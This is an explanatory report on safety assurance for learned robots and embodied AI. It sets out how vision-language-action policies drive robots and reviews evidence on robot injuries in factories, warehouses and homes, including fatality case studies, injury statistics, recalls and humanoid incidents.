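# Safety assurance of robots and embodied AI in factories and homes

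## What is a learned robot, and what does safety assurance mean?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through motors. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. A learned robot instead uses a model, called a learned policy, that turns sensor readings and a goal into motion. Developers train the model on recordings of robots doing tasks, often while a person steers them. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with argument and evidence that other people can check, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have done this for programmed robots for decades, largely by controlling where the machine can move and who can be there at the time. That approach is harder to apply to learned robots, because nobody specifies their movements in advance and some of their makers want to sell them for use in crowded spaces.

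Much of the writing on the subject uses the wider term embodied AI, which means an AI system that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a robot. The term also covers driverless cars and delivery drones. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Embodied AI* that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from older robotics. But the difference they point to is real. Many industrial arms lack the autonomy and reasoning of newer AI systems, and chatbots have these abilities but no body.

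### A fenced arm, a shared bench and a robot that takes instructions

A welding arm in a car plant, for example, follows a path programmed by an engineer. It works all day inside a fenced cell, and opening the gate stops it. The safety engineer needs to know very little about the people nearby except that they are outside the fence, and most of the safety argument depends on the fence, the gate switch and the stop circuit.

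A collaborative arm works without a fence, for example holding parts for a worker across a bench. It still follows a programmed path, but a person's hand or head could be in that path at any moment. Manufacturers reduce the risk by limiting the arm's speed and force, or by adding sensors that slow or stop it when someone comes close. The engineer has to work out where contact could happen and how hard it would be. This is laborious but feasible, because the path is known in advance and the bench doesn't move.

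A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. When one runs a mobile robot, neither the robot's path nor the room is specified in advance. A developer could fix the random numbers inside the policy, so that the same inputs always produced the same motion, and still have no way to list what the robot would do in a kitchen it had never entered. For this reason, a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in mid-2026 is slightly off when it contrasts "deterministic" traditional industrial robots with "probabilistic" newer machines.

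Learned robots can also be fenced off. According to Mint, humanoids from the Oregon company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Krishna writes in *Agility Robotics Becomes First US Humanoid Robotics Company to Go Public* that earlier versions of Agility's robot, Digit, need safety barriers, and that the company designed the upcoming Digit 5 to work without them. Without a barrier, a wrong movement that might otherwise only drop a box can hit a person.

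### From camera image to motor command

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, describes running a vision-language-action model on wheeled robots with two arms, simple grippers, a torso lift and four cameras: one facing forward, one backward and one on each wrist. Someone might tell one of these robots to put the dishes in the sink.

The model receives the instruction as text, together with the four camera images and the robot's readings of its own joint angles, grippers, torso position and base speed. It first writes a short text naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses a smaller set of weights, called the action expert, to turn that subtask and the current images into an action chunk, which is a short run of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, plus target speeds for the base. The action expert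 starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in ten steps. The robot passes the next target to its motor controllers fifty times a second. The model then produces the next chunk using new images. It updates the subtask less often, and names a new one once the plate is in the sink.

Black and colleagues write the two stages as a product of probabilities:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) \; \pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

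Here *o* stands for the images and readings, *ℓ* for the instruction, *ℓ̂* for the subtask and *a* for the action chunk. The movement term contains *ℓ̂* but not *ℓ*, so the spoken request reaches the arms only through the subtask text. If a parent says "clear the table, but leave the knife where it is", the exception affects the arms only if the chosen subtasks reflect it. The subtask stage uses all four cameras, but the movement stage uses only the forward and wrist cameras. This is also a concern because the base can drive in any direction, including backwards.

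What to pick up, in what order and along which path are all outputs of the learned model. The conventional parts are few: the cameras, sensors and motors, and the controllers that track the targets. These are PD (proportional-derivative) controllers, which in a common form compute a motor command

$$u = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

so that a joint pushes harder the further its position *q* is from the target, and eases off as its speed rises. Engineers can analyse that formula on paper, but it tracks a bad target as closely as a good one. Black and colleagues used it "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection", which means that no conventional software in their robot checked whether a movement would hit something. That may do for an experiment. In a product, someone would have to add the check.

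The successor model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), adds another learned part, a separate model that generates an image of how the scene should look a moment later. The policy can take that image as a goal. The end of the chain still has the PD controller and, for commands that specify a hand position, inverse kinematics, the geometry that converts the position into joint angles. Each action chunk holds 50 steps, which is one second of movement on most of the robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them between runs of the model. A child who steps in just after the cameras have taken their pictures may therefore have no effect on the motion for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, plus computing time. The training allowed for computing delays of up to 0.24 seconds.

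Other developers divide the work differently. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that one model can perform all these functions, or developers can spread them over learned and engineered components, so an assessor has to check which parts of each robot are learned. This matters after a failure. In one of the paper's examples, a gripper closes and misses the cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip unsuitable or the motion late, and an assessor cannot tell which from the miss alone.

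### Where these robots work in late 2026

Warehouses and factories have the clearest record. Gonzales (2026), in *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone*, reported in November that Agility claims more than 65,000 hours of operation for Digit and that its customers include the logistics company GXO, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the parts maker Schaeffler. GXO's own count is more than 100,000 plastic totes moved at one warehouse in Georgia, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Most of the figures for homes are for machines ordered or built. The Californian company 1X (2026) said in April that it had sold its first year's production of the home robot NEO, over 10,000 units, within five days of the launch in October 2025, and that it planned the first customer shipments for 2026. In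 China, PrimeBOT announced its 10,000th personal robot on 8 November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. The same article cites a market researcher's estimate that AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids and Unitree about 5,900 in the first half of 2026. These totals don't show how many of the machines run a learned policy or do useful work.

A person may also steer a home robot remotely. Gao and colleagues define autonomy by how far the task, the recovery from errors and continued operation depend on human help, and NEO has more than one level of autonomy by this definition. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, NEO will at first do only basic chores alone. For anything else, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot through a virtual-reality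 headset. Owners can also steer it themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a headset. In an early press trial, with a person controlling every movement, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

Coaching falls between autonomy and remote control. Ai and colleagues describe a person talking π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with the person choosing the subtasks and the policy producing the movements. Anyone who collects safety evidence should count autonomous, coached and remotely driven hours separately. An hour without injury under remote control gives evidence about the operator, the hardware and the connection, but almost none about the policy alone. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment firm's review of filings and press releases, found no published figure for the share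 of tasks that need a person. If that is right, outsiders cannot tell how many of Agility's 65,000 hours were unaided.

### A robot for one kitchen

The discussion below uses a hypothetical kitchen robot as an example. The robot weighs 60 kg, twice as much as NEO, moves on wheels and has two arms. It runs a vision-language-action model similar to π0.5. When someone asks aloud, it clears the kitchen table, which may hold plates, glasses, a sharp knife and a pot that is still hot. A toddler and an older adult live in the home.

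The robot's top speed is 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace. It takes 0.1 s to react to a stop signal and another 0.4 s to stop. At full speed, it travels 0.1 m before the brakes act and, if it slows evenly, another 0.2 m while braking, or 0.3 m in all. Its kinetic energy at that speed is ½ × 60 × 1.0² = 30 joules, about that of a 3 kg weight after falling one metre. A policy that executes 0.3 s or more of movement between updates, as π0.7 does, could not guarantee a reaction within 0.1 s, so a faster mechanism has to trigger the stop.

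### The words safety engineers use

*Harm* is injury to a person or damage to their health; some definitions add damage to property. A *hazard* is a condition or system state that can lead to harm. The kitchen robot swinging a knife while the toddler stands within reach is a hazard, even if the child walks away unhurt. *Risk* combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. A pinched finger every few months and a scald once in a thousand years may both call for action, and ranking them requires considering both severity and likelihood.

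A *safety function* is one whose failure would raise the risk of harm, such as stopping when a person comes near. Safety functions are harder to identify in a learned robot than in a welding arm. A household robot that fails to recognise a plate may only leave it on the table, but the same robot could mistake a knife for a spoon and set it down beside a toddler. Recognising cutlery is therefore a safety function, whether or not anybody documented it as one.

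A *safe state* is a condition the robot can enter after a fault in which it no longer endangers anyone. For the welding arm, that usually means standing still with the power off. A safe state is harder to find for a two-legged robot, because one that loses power "can fall over and crush you", as Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Journal in the report that Mint carried. The kitchen robot mostly avoids that problem because it has wheels. But standing still is a poor safe state for it if it freezes while holding the hot pot over the edge of the table, or with its base across the doorway that the older adult needs.

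*Operating conditions* are the places, people, objects and tasks for which somebody claims the robot is safe. A factory can mark the robot's work area with paint on the floor. The kitchen robot's conditions would have to include wet tiles, poor light, a child under the table and anything a member of the household might ask for. *Assurance* is justified confidence in the safety claim, and engineers set out the justification in a document called a safety case. A robot can be safe without assurance, but then nobody can know that it is, and a buyer has to rely on the maker's word.

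### Reliable and safe

A reliable robot does its task consistently, while a safe one keeps risk within stated limits. A robot can have either property without the other, but the two often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

Safety is different from reliability. Suppose the kitchen robot halts, arms lowered and gripper empty, whenever its cameras register something unfamiliar. It leaves half the dishes on the table, and the family stops using it. That robot is unreliable but, within its operating conditions, quite safe. Suppose instead that it clears the table in all of a thousand runs, but each time leaves the knife at the edge of a low counter where the toddler can reach it. Every run counts as a success. The robot followed its instruction, with no motor failure or collision, so better motors would not remove the danger. They would not help either in a similar case from Perlo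 and colleagues, in which a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide.

Success rates, the usual measure of progress in robotics, do not capture the distinction. The Physical AI Safety Institute's 2026 white paper, *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, puts published rates at around 80 to 90 percent in controlled benchmarks and notes that a failure may mean freezing up, breaking something fragile or colliding with a person. Two robots with the same 90 percent success rate can therefore pose very different risks. The institute expects developers to fix these failures, since nobody will buy a robot that fails so often, and worries more about robots that do well in evaluation and then cause harm in use.

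The commercial argument works for failures that customers see every week, but it is much weaker for rare ones. If the kitchen robot clears the table once a day and knocks the toddler over once in 3,000 clearings, most families would own it for years and think it flawless, even though across 10,000 such households it would knock down about three children a day.

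## How do robots injure people at work?

Robots have worked in American factories since 1961, and the first recorded US death involving a robot was in 1979. An arm that retrieved parts in a car plant struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the worker for another half hour. Layne (2023) recounts the case in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* and then counts later deaths. Layne works for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US federal agency that researches workplace injuries and has investigated several robot deaths in detail.

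### Forty-one deaths, mostly at fixed machines

Because US death records had no separate code for robots, Layne searched the written descriptions in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal register that draws on death certificates, medical examiners, news reports and government files. The keywords included "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided". Layne then read each match to check that a robot had played a part. The test was broad enough to include a fatal fall during maintenance on a robot, or a death in another machine after a robot arm had knocked the person into it.

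The search found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, or about three every two years. Fixed robots accounted for 34 (83%) and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases (78%), the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power. The descriptions mentioned maintenance in 24 cases (59%). Of these, 17 named the task, and in 12 it was a small job such as clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

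Layne treats these shares as minimums, because a short description may leave out what the person was doing. Descriptions from 1992 to 2004 mentioned maintenance in 42% of deaths, and those from 2005 to 2017 in 73%. Maintenance may have come to account for a larger share of deaths, but the register also gave more space to each description from 2011 onward. The later figure is probably closer to the true share for the whole period.

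Workers have continued to die in robot accidents since 2017. *Accident Search Results*, a list from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), includes a worker crushed by a spot-welding robot in September 2022 and another crushed by a robot arm in February 2024.

### Severe injuries: fingers, heads and feet

Employers under federal OSHA must report any non-fatal injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. OSHA estimates that this system covers about half of US workers, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022, an average of fewer than ten a year. By comparison, OSHA's *2024 Severe Injury Report Statistics* lists 9,034 reports of all kinds for that year.

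Fixed and mobile robots injured different parts of the body. The 54 accidents with fixed robots caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 accidents with mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. This makes sense because a fixed robot's arm works at about the height of a person's hands and chest, while a warehouse vehicle travels along the floor.

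Sanders and colleagues conclude that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual hands and feet, which is harder than detecting a whole person. A sensor that reliably detects someone walking up to a machine may still miss two fingers at the edge of a gripper.

### A thousand compensation claims in Ohio

Most injuries at work are too minor for either of those records. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers less severe injuries, using claims for medical costs and lost wages. A keyword search of the state insurer's files found 2,399 possible robot-related claims. Three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076.

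In 917 of these claims (85%), the worker needed only medical care or missed at most seven days of work. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses, followed by sprains of the arm and back. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the claims, overexertion and similar strains 21%, and falls, slips and trips 11%. The strains came from tasks such as lifting robot parts, pushing equipment and repeatedly loading workpieces. In 202 claims (19%), the robot had no power at the time. Many robot-related injuries therefore did not involve a robot moving unexpectedly, and better collision sensors would not have prevented them.

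The claims cost $8.3 million in total. The average claim cost $7,718 but the median was $532, because a few severe injuries account for most of the money. Six workers left permanently unable to do any job accounted for 49% of the total. The 114 falls cost about $21,500 each on average, but the median fall cost $767. Five falls in construction cost nearly $1.3 million, more than half the total for all falls. Without those five, the average fall would have cost about $10,800, still well above the average of about $6,100 for all other kinds of claim.

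Temporary workers made 114 of the claims, or 11%. These claims are recorded under services because an agency employed the workers, but 98 of the 114 were working in manufacturing. Adding those 98 to the 808 claims already recorded under manufacturing raises its share from 75% to 84%. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often don't know the site and may get too little safety training. Service-sector claims rose from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, a difference well within chance, though Suresh and colleagues say the rise deserves attention.

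Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and those involving eight or more days off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards and better technology helped. This is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. The 66% fall they report for manufacturing compares 68 claims in 2001 with 23 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Fewer factory jobs, or large employers leaving the state scheme to insure themselves, would also have reduced the number of claims, even if robots had become no safer.

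Suresh and colleagues classed 815 claims (76%) as "collaborative", but this figure is not evidence that the fenceless arms sold as collaborative robots injure more or fewer people than other robots do. Reviewers applied the label to types of work such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, so it could include someone loading parts for an old welding robot. The claim descriptions were only one to three sentences long and gave little detail about the machine. In 55% of claims the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in another 14% it was.

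### Why the three counts differ

| Record | What gets a case into it | Robot cases | Share with mobile robots | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US death register, 1992–2017 | A death at work | 41 | 17% | Crushing in running machinery |
| Federal severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | Hospital stay, amputation or loss of an eye | 77 | 30% | Lost fingers, fractures |
| Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | A claim to the state insurer | 1,076 | 6% | Cuts, bruises, sprains |

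Each record includes only accidents that meet its threshold for severity. A lost fingertip always counts as a severe injury, even if the worker goes home the same day, which helps explain why finger injuries are so common in the severe injury reports. A back strained by loading parts usually doesn't appear in those reports, and almost never appears in a death register. The records also cover different periods and places. The severe injury reports are the most recent of the three, which may be one reason a larger share of them involve mobile robots.

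The deaths and the Ohio claims can be compared a little more closely, because both studies sorted events with the same federal coding scheme. Workers caught in or compressed by equipment account for 25 of the 41 deaths but only 144 of the 1,076 claims. Workers struck by an object or equipment account for five deaths and 301 claims. Dividing deaths by claims for each kind of event, and then one result by the other, gives

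$$\frac{25/144}{5/301} \approx 10$$

The ratio of the two fractions suggests that being caught is roughly ten times as likely to be fatal as being struck. The fractions mean little separately, because the deaths are national and the claims come only from Ohio. The estimate rests on just five deaths in one category and assumes that Ohio's mix of injuries is typical, but it fits what investigators found at individual sites, where the victim was usually trapped between the robot and a stationary object.

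The records also have gaps that thresholds don't explain. Layne counted six robot deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, while the Ohio claims for 2001 to 2020 include only one death. The counts differ partly because they cover different years, and probably also because the state scheme insures only about two-thirds of Ohio's workers and leaves out most very large employers. At least 71% of all the robot deaths in Layne's study were at workplaces with more than 100 employees.

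### A die-casting plant, July 1984

These statistics don't show how an experienced worker comes to be standing behind a moving robot. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) reconstructed one such death from a site visit and interviews in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*. They believed it was the first publicly documented case in the United States, as the 1979 death was little known at the time.

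The plant, in Michigan, cast metal parts. One of its robots took each casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it into a tank to cool and placed it in a press that trimmed the edges. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute. Safety rails with a gate ran along two sides of the robot's working area, and opening the gate triggered an electrical interlock. But the rails left a gap of 81 cm between the gate and the casting machine, and one of 48 cm between the far end of the rail and the press. The company had installed a steel post 10 cm thick inside the area to stop the arm if it swung out of control.

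A 34-year-old operator entered the railed-off area around a robot while it was running. He had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course about three weeks earlier. He either climbed the rail or walked through a gap in it, so the gate stayed closed and its interlock was not triggered. Nobody knows why he went in. He had an air hose with him, and colleagues thought he might have been blowing scrap metal off the floor, a job that someone else normally did with the robot on hold.

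The robot turned through its normal cycle. Its back end, which people tend to watch less than the arm, swung round and pinned him against the post. The robot then stalled, but its hydraulics kept pressing on his chest. The operator of the next machine could not see him and went to look only after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers tried several times to move the robot with its teach pendant, the handheld unit used for programming, but failed. The director of manufacturing freed him with a pendant from another robot. He died five days later.

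CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) describes an operator who died of brain damage after sustained pressure from a robot stopped his heart and breathing. The medical examiner found no physical signs of crushing. Because sustained pressure can kill, a robot that stalls against a person is not in a safe state.

### A driverless forklift, December 2015

The second case happened at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2018) gives the investigators' preliminary account.

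Driverless forklifts moved pallets of bottles around the warehouse, steering by lasers and reflectors. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle in its path, it stopped and sounded an alarm, then carried on as soon as the obstacle was gone. The manufacturer's manual therefore required workers to press an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, so that the forklift could not move again until somebody reset it by hand.

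Long strips of plastic often tore off the pallet wrapping and stuck to the forks. If a strip hung into the sensors' field, the forklift treated it as an obstacle, and employees said this happened frequently. On 9 December an alarm sounded, and a 45-year-old dock coordinator apparently went to remove a strip without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him. When he pulled the plastic away, the sensors no longer detected an obstacle, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

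A colleague who heard noises over the radio looked into the warehouse and saw him slumped over the machine. The forklift then started moving again, and the colleague ran to it and pressed the emergency stop.

The forklift had signs warning against standing under the forks. After the death, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, the company trained employees to press the emergency stop before clearing an obstacle and to cut plastic strips away with a long-handled tool. Both measures would help, but neither changed the automatic restart.

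### Entry, live power and restart

In both cases, someone approached a robot that still had power, probably to deal with something small, and the robot moved as its designers intended. The die-casting robot had never stopped, so its movement was unexpected only to the operator. The forklift had stopped and then restarted.

Other investigations also found unexpected restarts, with different triggers. Layne describes one worker who died after a light sensor was accidentally tripped, setting a robotic platform in motion. Another was on top of a robot looking for his maintenance tools when the injection-moulding machine began its next cycle. Sanderson and colleagues report that in Japan, one worker restarted a robot before he had got completely out of its way, and another died when a colleague switched on a welding robot without knowing he was inside its working area. In *FACE Investigations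 Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a demolition machine operator who wore the remote control on his waist. He bumped it against the machine while moving a cable, and the machine pinned him to a wall. He survived with severe injuries.

The standard defence is lockout. Before going in, the worker cuts the machine's power and padlocks the switch, so nobody can turn it back on until the worker comes out and removes the lock. This prevents a restart triggered by a clear sensor field, a timer or a colleague at the control panel. Done properly, lockout would almost certainly have saved the die-cast operator. In the forklift case, even the emergency stop, a weaker measure, would have prevented the automatic restart.

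People skip lockout because shutting the machine down can take longer than the job itself, such as pulling a strip of plastic off a fork. They are more tempted to skip it when the same fault comes up several times a shift. Some tasks also need the power on. An engineer who is teaching a robot a new path, or looking for a fault that shows up only in motion, has to be near a live machine. Sanderson and colleagues accept this for programming and recommend moving the robot at a slow, safe speed while someone is inside.

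The kitchen robot would create the same situation. Suppose its gripper snags on a tablecloth, the robot stops, and the older adult reaches in to pull the cloth free. If the software resumes as soon as the cameras show nothing in the way, the arm will move the moment the cloth comes loose. A person at home is unlikely to padlock the power switch off before reaching in. The die-casting robot repeated the same 27 steps every minute, so a person could learn where it would go next, but someone standing beside an arm controlled by a learned policy could not know that.

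### Korea, Sweden and the question of blame

Korean records also link robot injuries to maintenance and faults. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which a robot injured an operator. Maintenance accounted for 43% of them. Another 46% happened during operation, but mostly during abnormal tasks, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. The robot jammed, caught or crushed the person in 52% of the accidents and collided with them in 36%. Hands and fingers were hurt most often (31%), followed by the head and face (24%).

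Older Swedish data show a similar split. Of 36 accidents that Sanderson and colleagues cite, 14 happened during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setup. In 1977, Sweden had one accident for every 40 robots in use. Few later sources give such a rate.

Investigators often blame the victim, at least in part. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor in the 1984 death, because his instructors and colleagues had warned him not to go in. Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone entered a dangerous place or touched a dangerous part.

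Unsafe behaviour by workers is too narrow an explanation for robot injuries. In the Michigan case, the barrier had a gap wide enough to walk through, and neither the victim nor the managers had noticed that someone could be trapped against the post. Lee and colleagues themselves trace much of the unsafe behaviour to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines, all of which the employer controls. CDC reports that in two early surveys, entry against the rules accounted for only 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden, while programming and repair accounted for the largest share in both. Most of the injured workers were probably where their jobs required them to be. A safety plan that relies on keeping workers away from the robot therefore also has to cover the tasks that require them to approach it.

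### Mobile robots in warehouses

Workers in warehouses with robots enter the robots' area every day. In an Amazon warehouse that Fortune (2019) visited, wheeled robots carried shelves behind a chain-link fence, and an employee went in to pick up fallen goods or clear a traffic jam. She wore a belt that made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or take another route. Most of the robots keep moving while she works, unlike in a lockout. Unlike the bottling plant's procedure, the belt protects her as she moves, without her having to remember a separate stop for each obstacle.

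Collisions cause only some of the injuries in these buildings. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries were about 40% lower at the sites with robots, but minor ones were higher, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), from Greenwood's own university, George Mason, attributes the drop in severe injuries to robots taking over heavy lifting and long walks. In that account, a severe injury is one that keeps someone off work, such as a broken bone. Sprains, strains and repetitive-motion injuries count as non-severe, even when the employer has to move the worker to lighter duties.

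Other injury counts at the same company show the opposite. According to Engadget, the investigative outlet Reveal found that serious injury rates between 2016 and 2019 were 50% higher at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. The labour blog OnLabor cites a report by the SOC, a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at sites with robots in 2019, a rate over 54% higher than at sites without robots.

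Different definitions of "serious" may explain much of the conflict. If Reveal and the SOC count a strain that puts someone on light duty as serious, while Burtch and his colleagues count it as minor, both results can be right, because robotic sites could have fewer broken bones but many more shoulder strains. Robotic sites may also differ from older ones in size, pace or the goods they handle, which would affect a simple comparison of rates. None of these figures separates injuries in which a robot hit someone from those caused by the work around it, such as a shoulder injury from picking items all day from shelves that a robot brings.

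## What harm have robots done in homes and public places?

The United States has no national count of the injuries caused by robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, because the federal surveillance system groups them with ordinary vacuum cleaners and mowers. These robots are the most common in homes, so they should offer the best evidence of how domestic robots hurt people.

### Why the United States has no count

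The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household goods, estimates product injuries through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). Coders read emergency department records from a sample of hospitals and assign a product code to each injury that involves a consumer product. CPSC then scales these cases up to a national estimate. According to CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020), one case can represent up to 50 nationally, and the product need only be associated with the injury, not its cause. NEISS would therefore count someone who trips over a parked robot vacuum, but under the same code as someone who trips over an ordinary vacuum.

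CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023) has separate codes for riding mowers, powered walk-behind mowers and unpowered push mowers, but none for robotic mowers. Its code for vacuum cleaners dates from 1972.

A researcher could search the coders' written comments for the word "robot", much as Layne searched death records. That would find only the cases in which somebody at the hospital noted the type of machine, and rare injuries might not reach the sample at all. Suppose robotic mowers sent 100 people a year to emergency departments, and each sampled case stood for 50. The sample would then contain two cases in an average year, and the chance of it containing none would be

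$$P(0) = e^{-100/50} \approx 0.14$$

or about one year in seven.

In July, CPSC (2026) acknowledged that NEISS was poor at detecting rare and fast-emerging hazards. The system covers roughly 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments, and 14 states have no participating hospital. CPSC expects a replacement that uses electronic health records from all 50 states to be fully working by the beginning of 2027. CPSC did not mention product codes in its announcement. Wider coverage will help with rare injuries, but it won't distinguish injuries caused by robotic mowers from those caused by other mowers unless somebody records the type of mower.

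### What ordinary mowers can tell us

Mowers of all kinds caused 70,381 injuries in the United States in 2023, according to Michigan Medicine's *7 essential lawn mower tips to know*, which cites CPSC. I-CASH's *Updates from the Field june 2023* (2023), a newsletter from an agricultural safety centre in Iowa, summarises a study of mower injuries in children under 18. Emergency departments treated an estimated 212,258 such injuries between 1990 and 2014, or 11.9 a year for every 100,000 children, and the annual rate fell by 59.9% over the period. Because these figures cover mowers in general, they can't show whether robotic mowers are safer or more dangerous than others.

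Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that most teenagers and adults injured by lawn mowers had put their hands into the mower to clear debris, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawnmower Injuries Remain Source of Serious Injury and High Costs* (2018). Factory workers get hurt in much the same way when they clear jams. The data did not show the type of mower, or whether the injured person was mowing or standing nearby. The second gap matters for robotic mowers because nobody walks behind them, so the people injured would be those handling the mower or those who happened to be in the garden.

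### Recalls, and a test on hedgehogs

Product recalls show which faults companies and regulators have found, though not how often those faults hurt people. In April 2008, the CPSC and Kyodo America recalled about 530 LawnBott robotic mowers (CPSC, 2008). The blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower, and a foot could reach them through a gap at the side.

Several later recalls concern heat. Justia's *Recalls* lists a March 2023 recall of docking stations for STIHL's robotic mowers because of a fire hazard. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) covers about 32,660 pool cleaners with an adapter that could overheat. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 more, because of the battery. This is not a full list. A household robot can start a fire while it is charging and nobody is using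 it, a danger that discussions of robot behaviour tend to miss. The kitchen robot would need a much larger battery than a pool cleaner does.

*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021) tested 18 robotic mowers on dead hedgehogs of four weight classes in three positions, and scored the damage from 0 to 4. Depending on the model, an encounter could injure or kill the animal. According to the paper, fixed blades stay exposed, while pivoting blades fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass. Pivoting blades can therefore limit the damage even if the mower has not detected anything.

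The test measures the severity of injuries but not their likelihood, which risk also depends on. The researchers could not say how often hedgehogs meet mowers or how live hedgehogs respond to them. The scores also can't be used to estimate the risk to a child, since a child's foot differs from a hedgehog in size, shape and movement. Still, the results are a good reason to test mowers against models of small hands and feet as well as obstacles the size of an adult's leg.

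### A humanoid thrashing on a hoist

The evidence about humanoids, by contrast, consists mostly of short videos and news stories about those videos, which often leave out what was controlling the robot.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an online monitor that groups news articles about AI incidents and adds AI-generated summaries. A July 2025 entry, *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, describes a Unitree H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane during a laboratory test. The crane collapsed, and the robot narrowly missed technicians. The entry reports no injuries.

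An OECD entry from May 2025, *Malfunctioning AI Robots Pose Immediate Safety and Future Employment Risks*, may describe the same event. It mentions factory robots that moved erratically during testing and damaged property, and attributes this to "improper tuning". Both entries involve a test, sudden uncontrolled movement, property damage and danger to workers. But the May entry refers to "separate incidents", gives no model and doesn't mention a crane, so it is unclear whether there was one H1 event or two.

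A later account, Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), describes a robot hanging from a hook while two technicians worked at a computer. A few seconds after they entered a command, the robot swung its arms hard towards them. They turned it round and disconnected it before it did any damage. The absence of damage conflicts with reports of a collapsed crane, and Infobae gives neither the robot's model nor the date.

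The OECD's July entry describes the H1 as a system for "autonomous or semi-autonomous" movement, but this refers to the product, not the software running that day. Balance control is one possible cause, though without the robot's logs this is only a guess. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng*, an article about a different robot, explains that a humanoid may automatically step or swing its arms to bring its centre of gravity back over its feet. If its feet are off the floor, those movements can't restore its balance, and a controller that keeps correcting could make the movements larger and larger.

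### Two children hit during performances

In June 2026, a humanoid robot performing a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach. The boy leaned in close and the robot's foot caught him during a spinning kick, according to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026). He crouched in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1, a smaller model than the H1.

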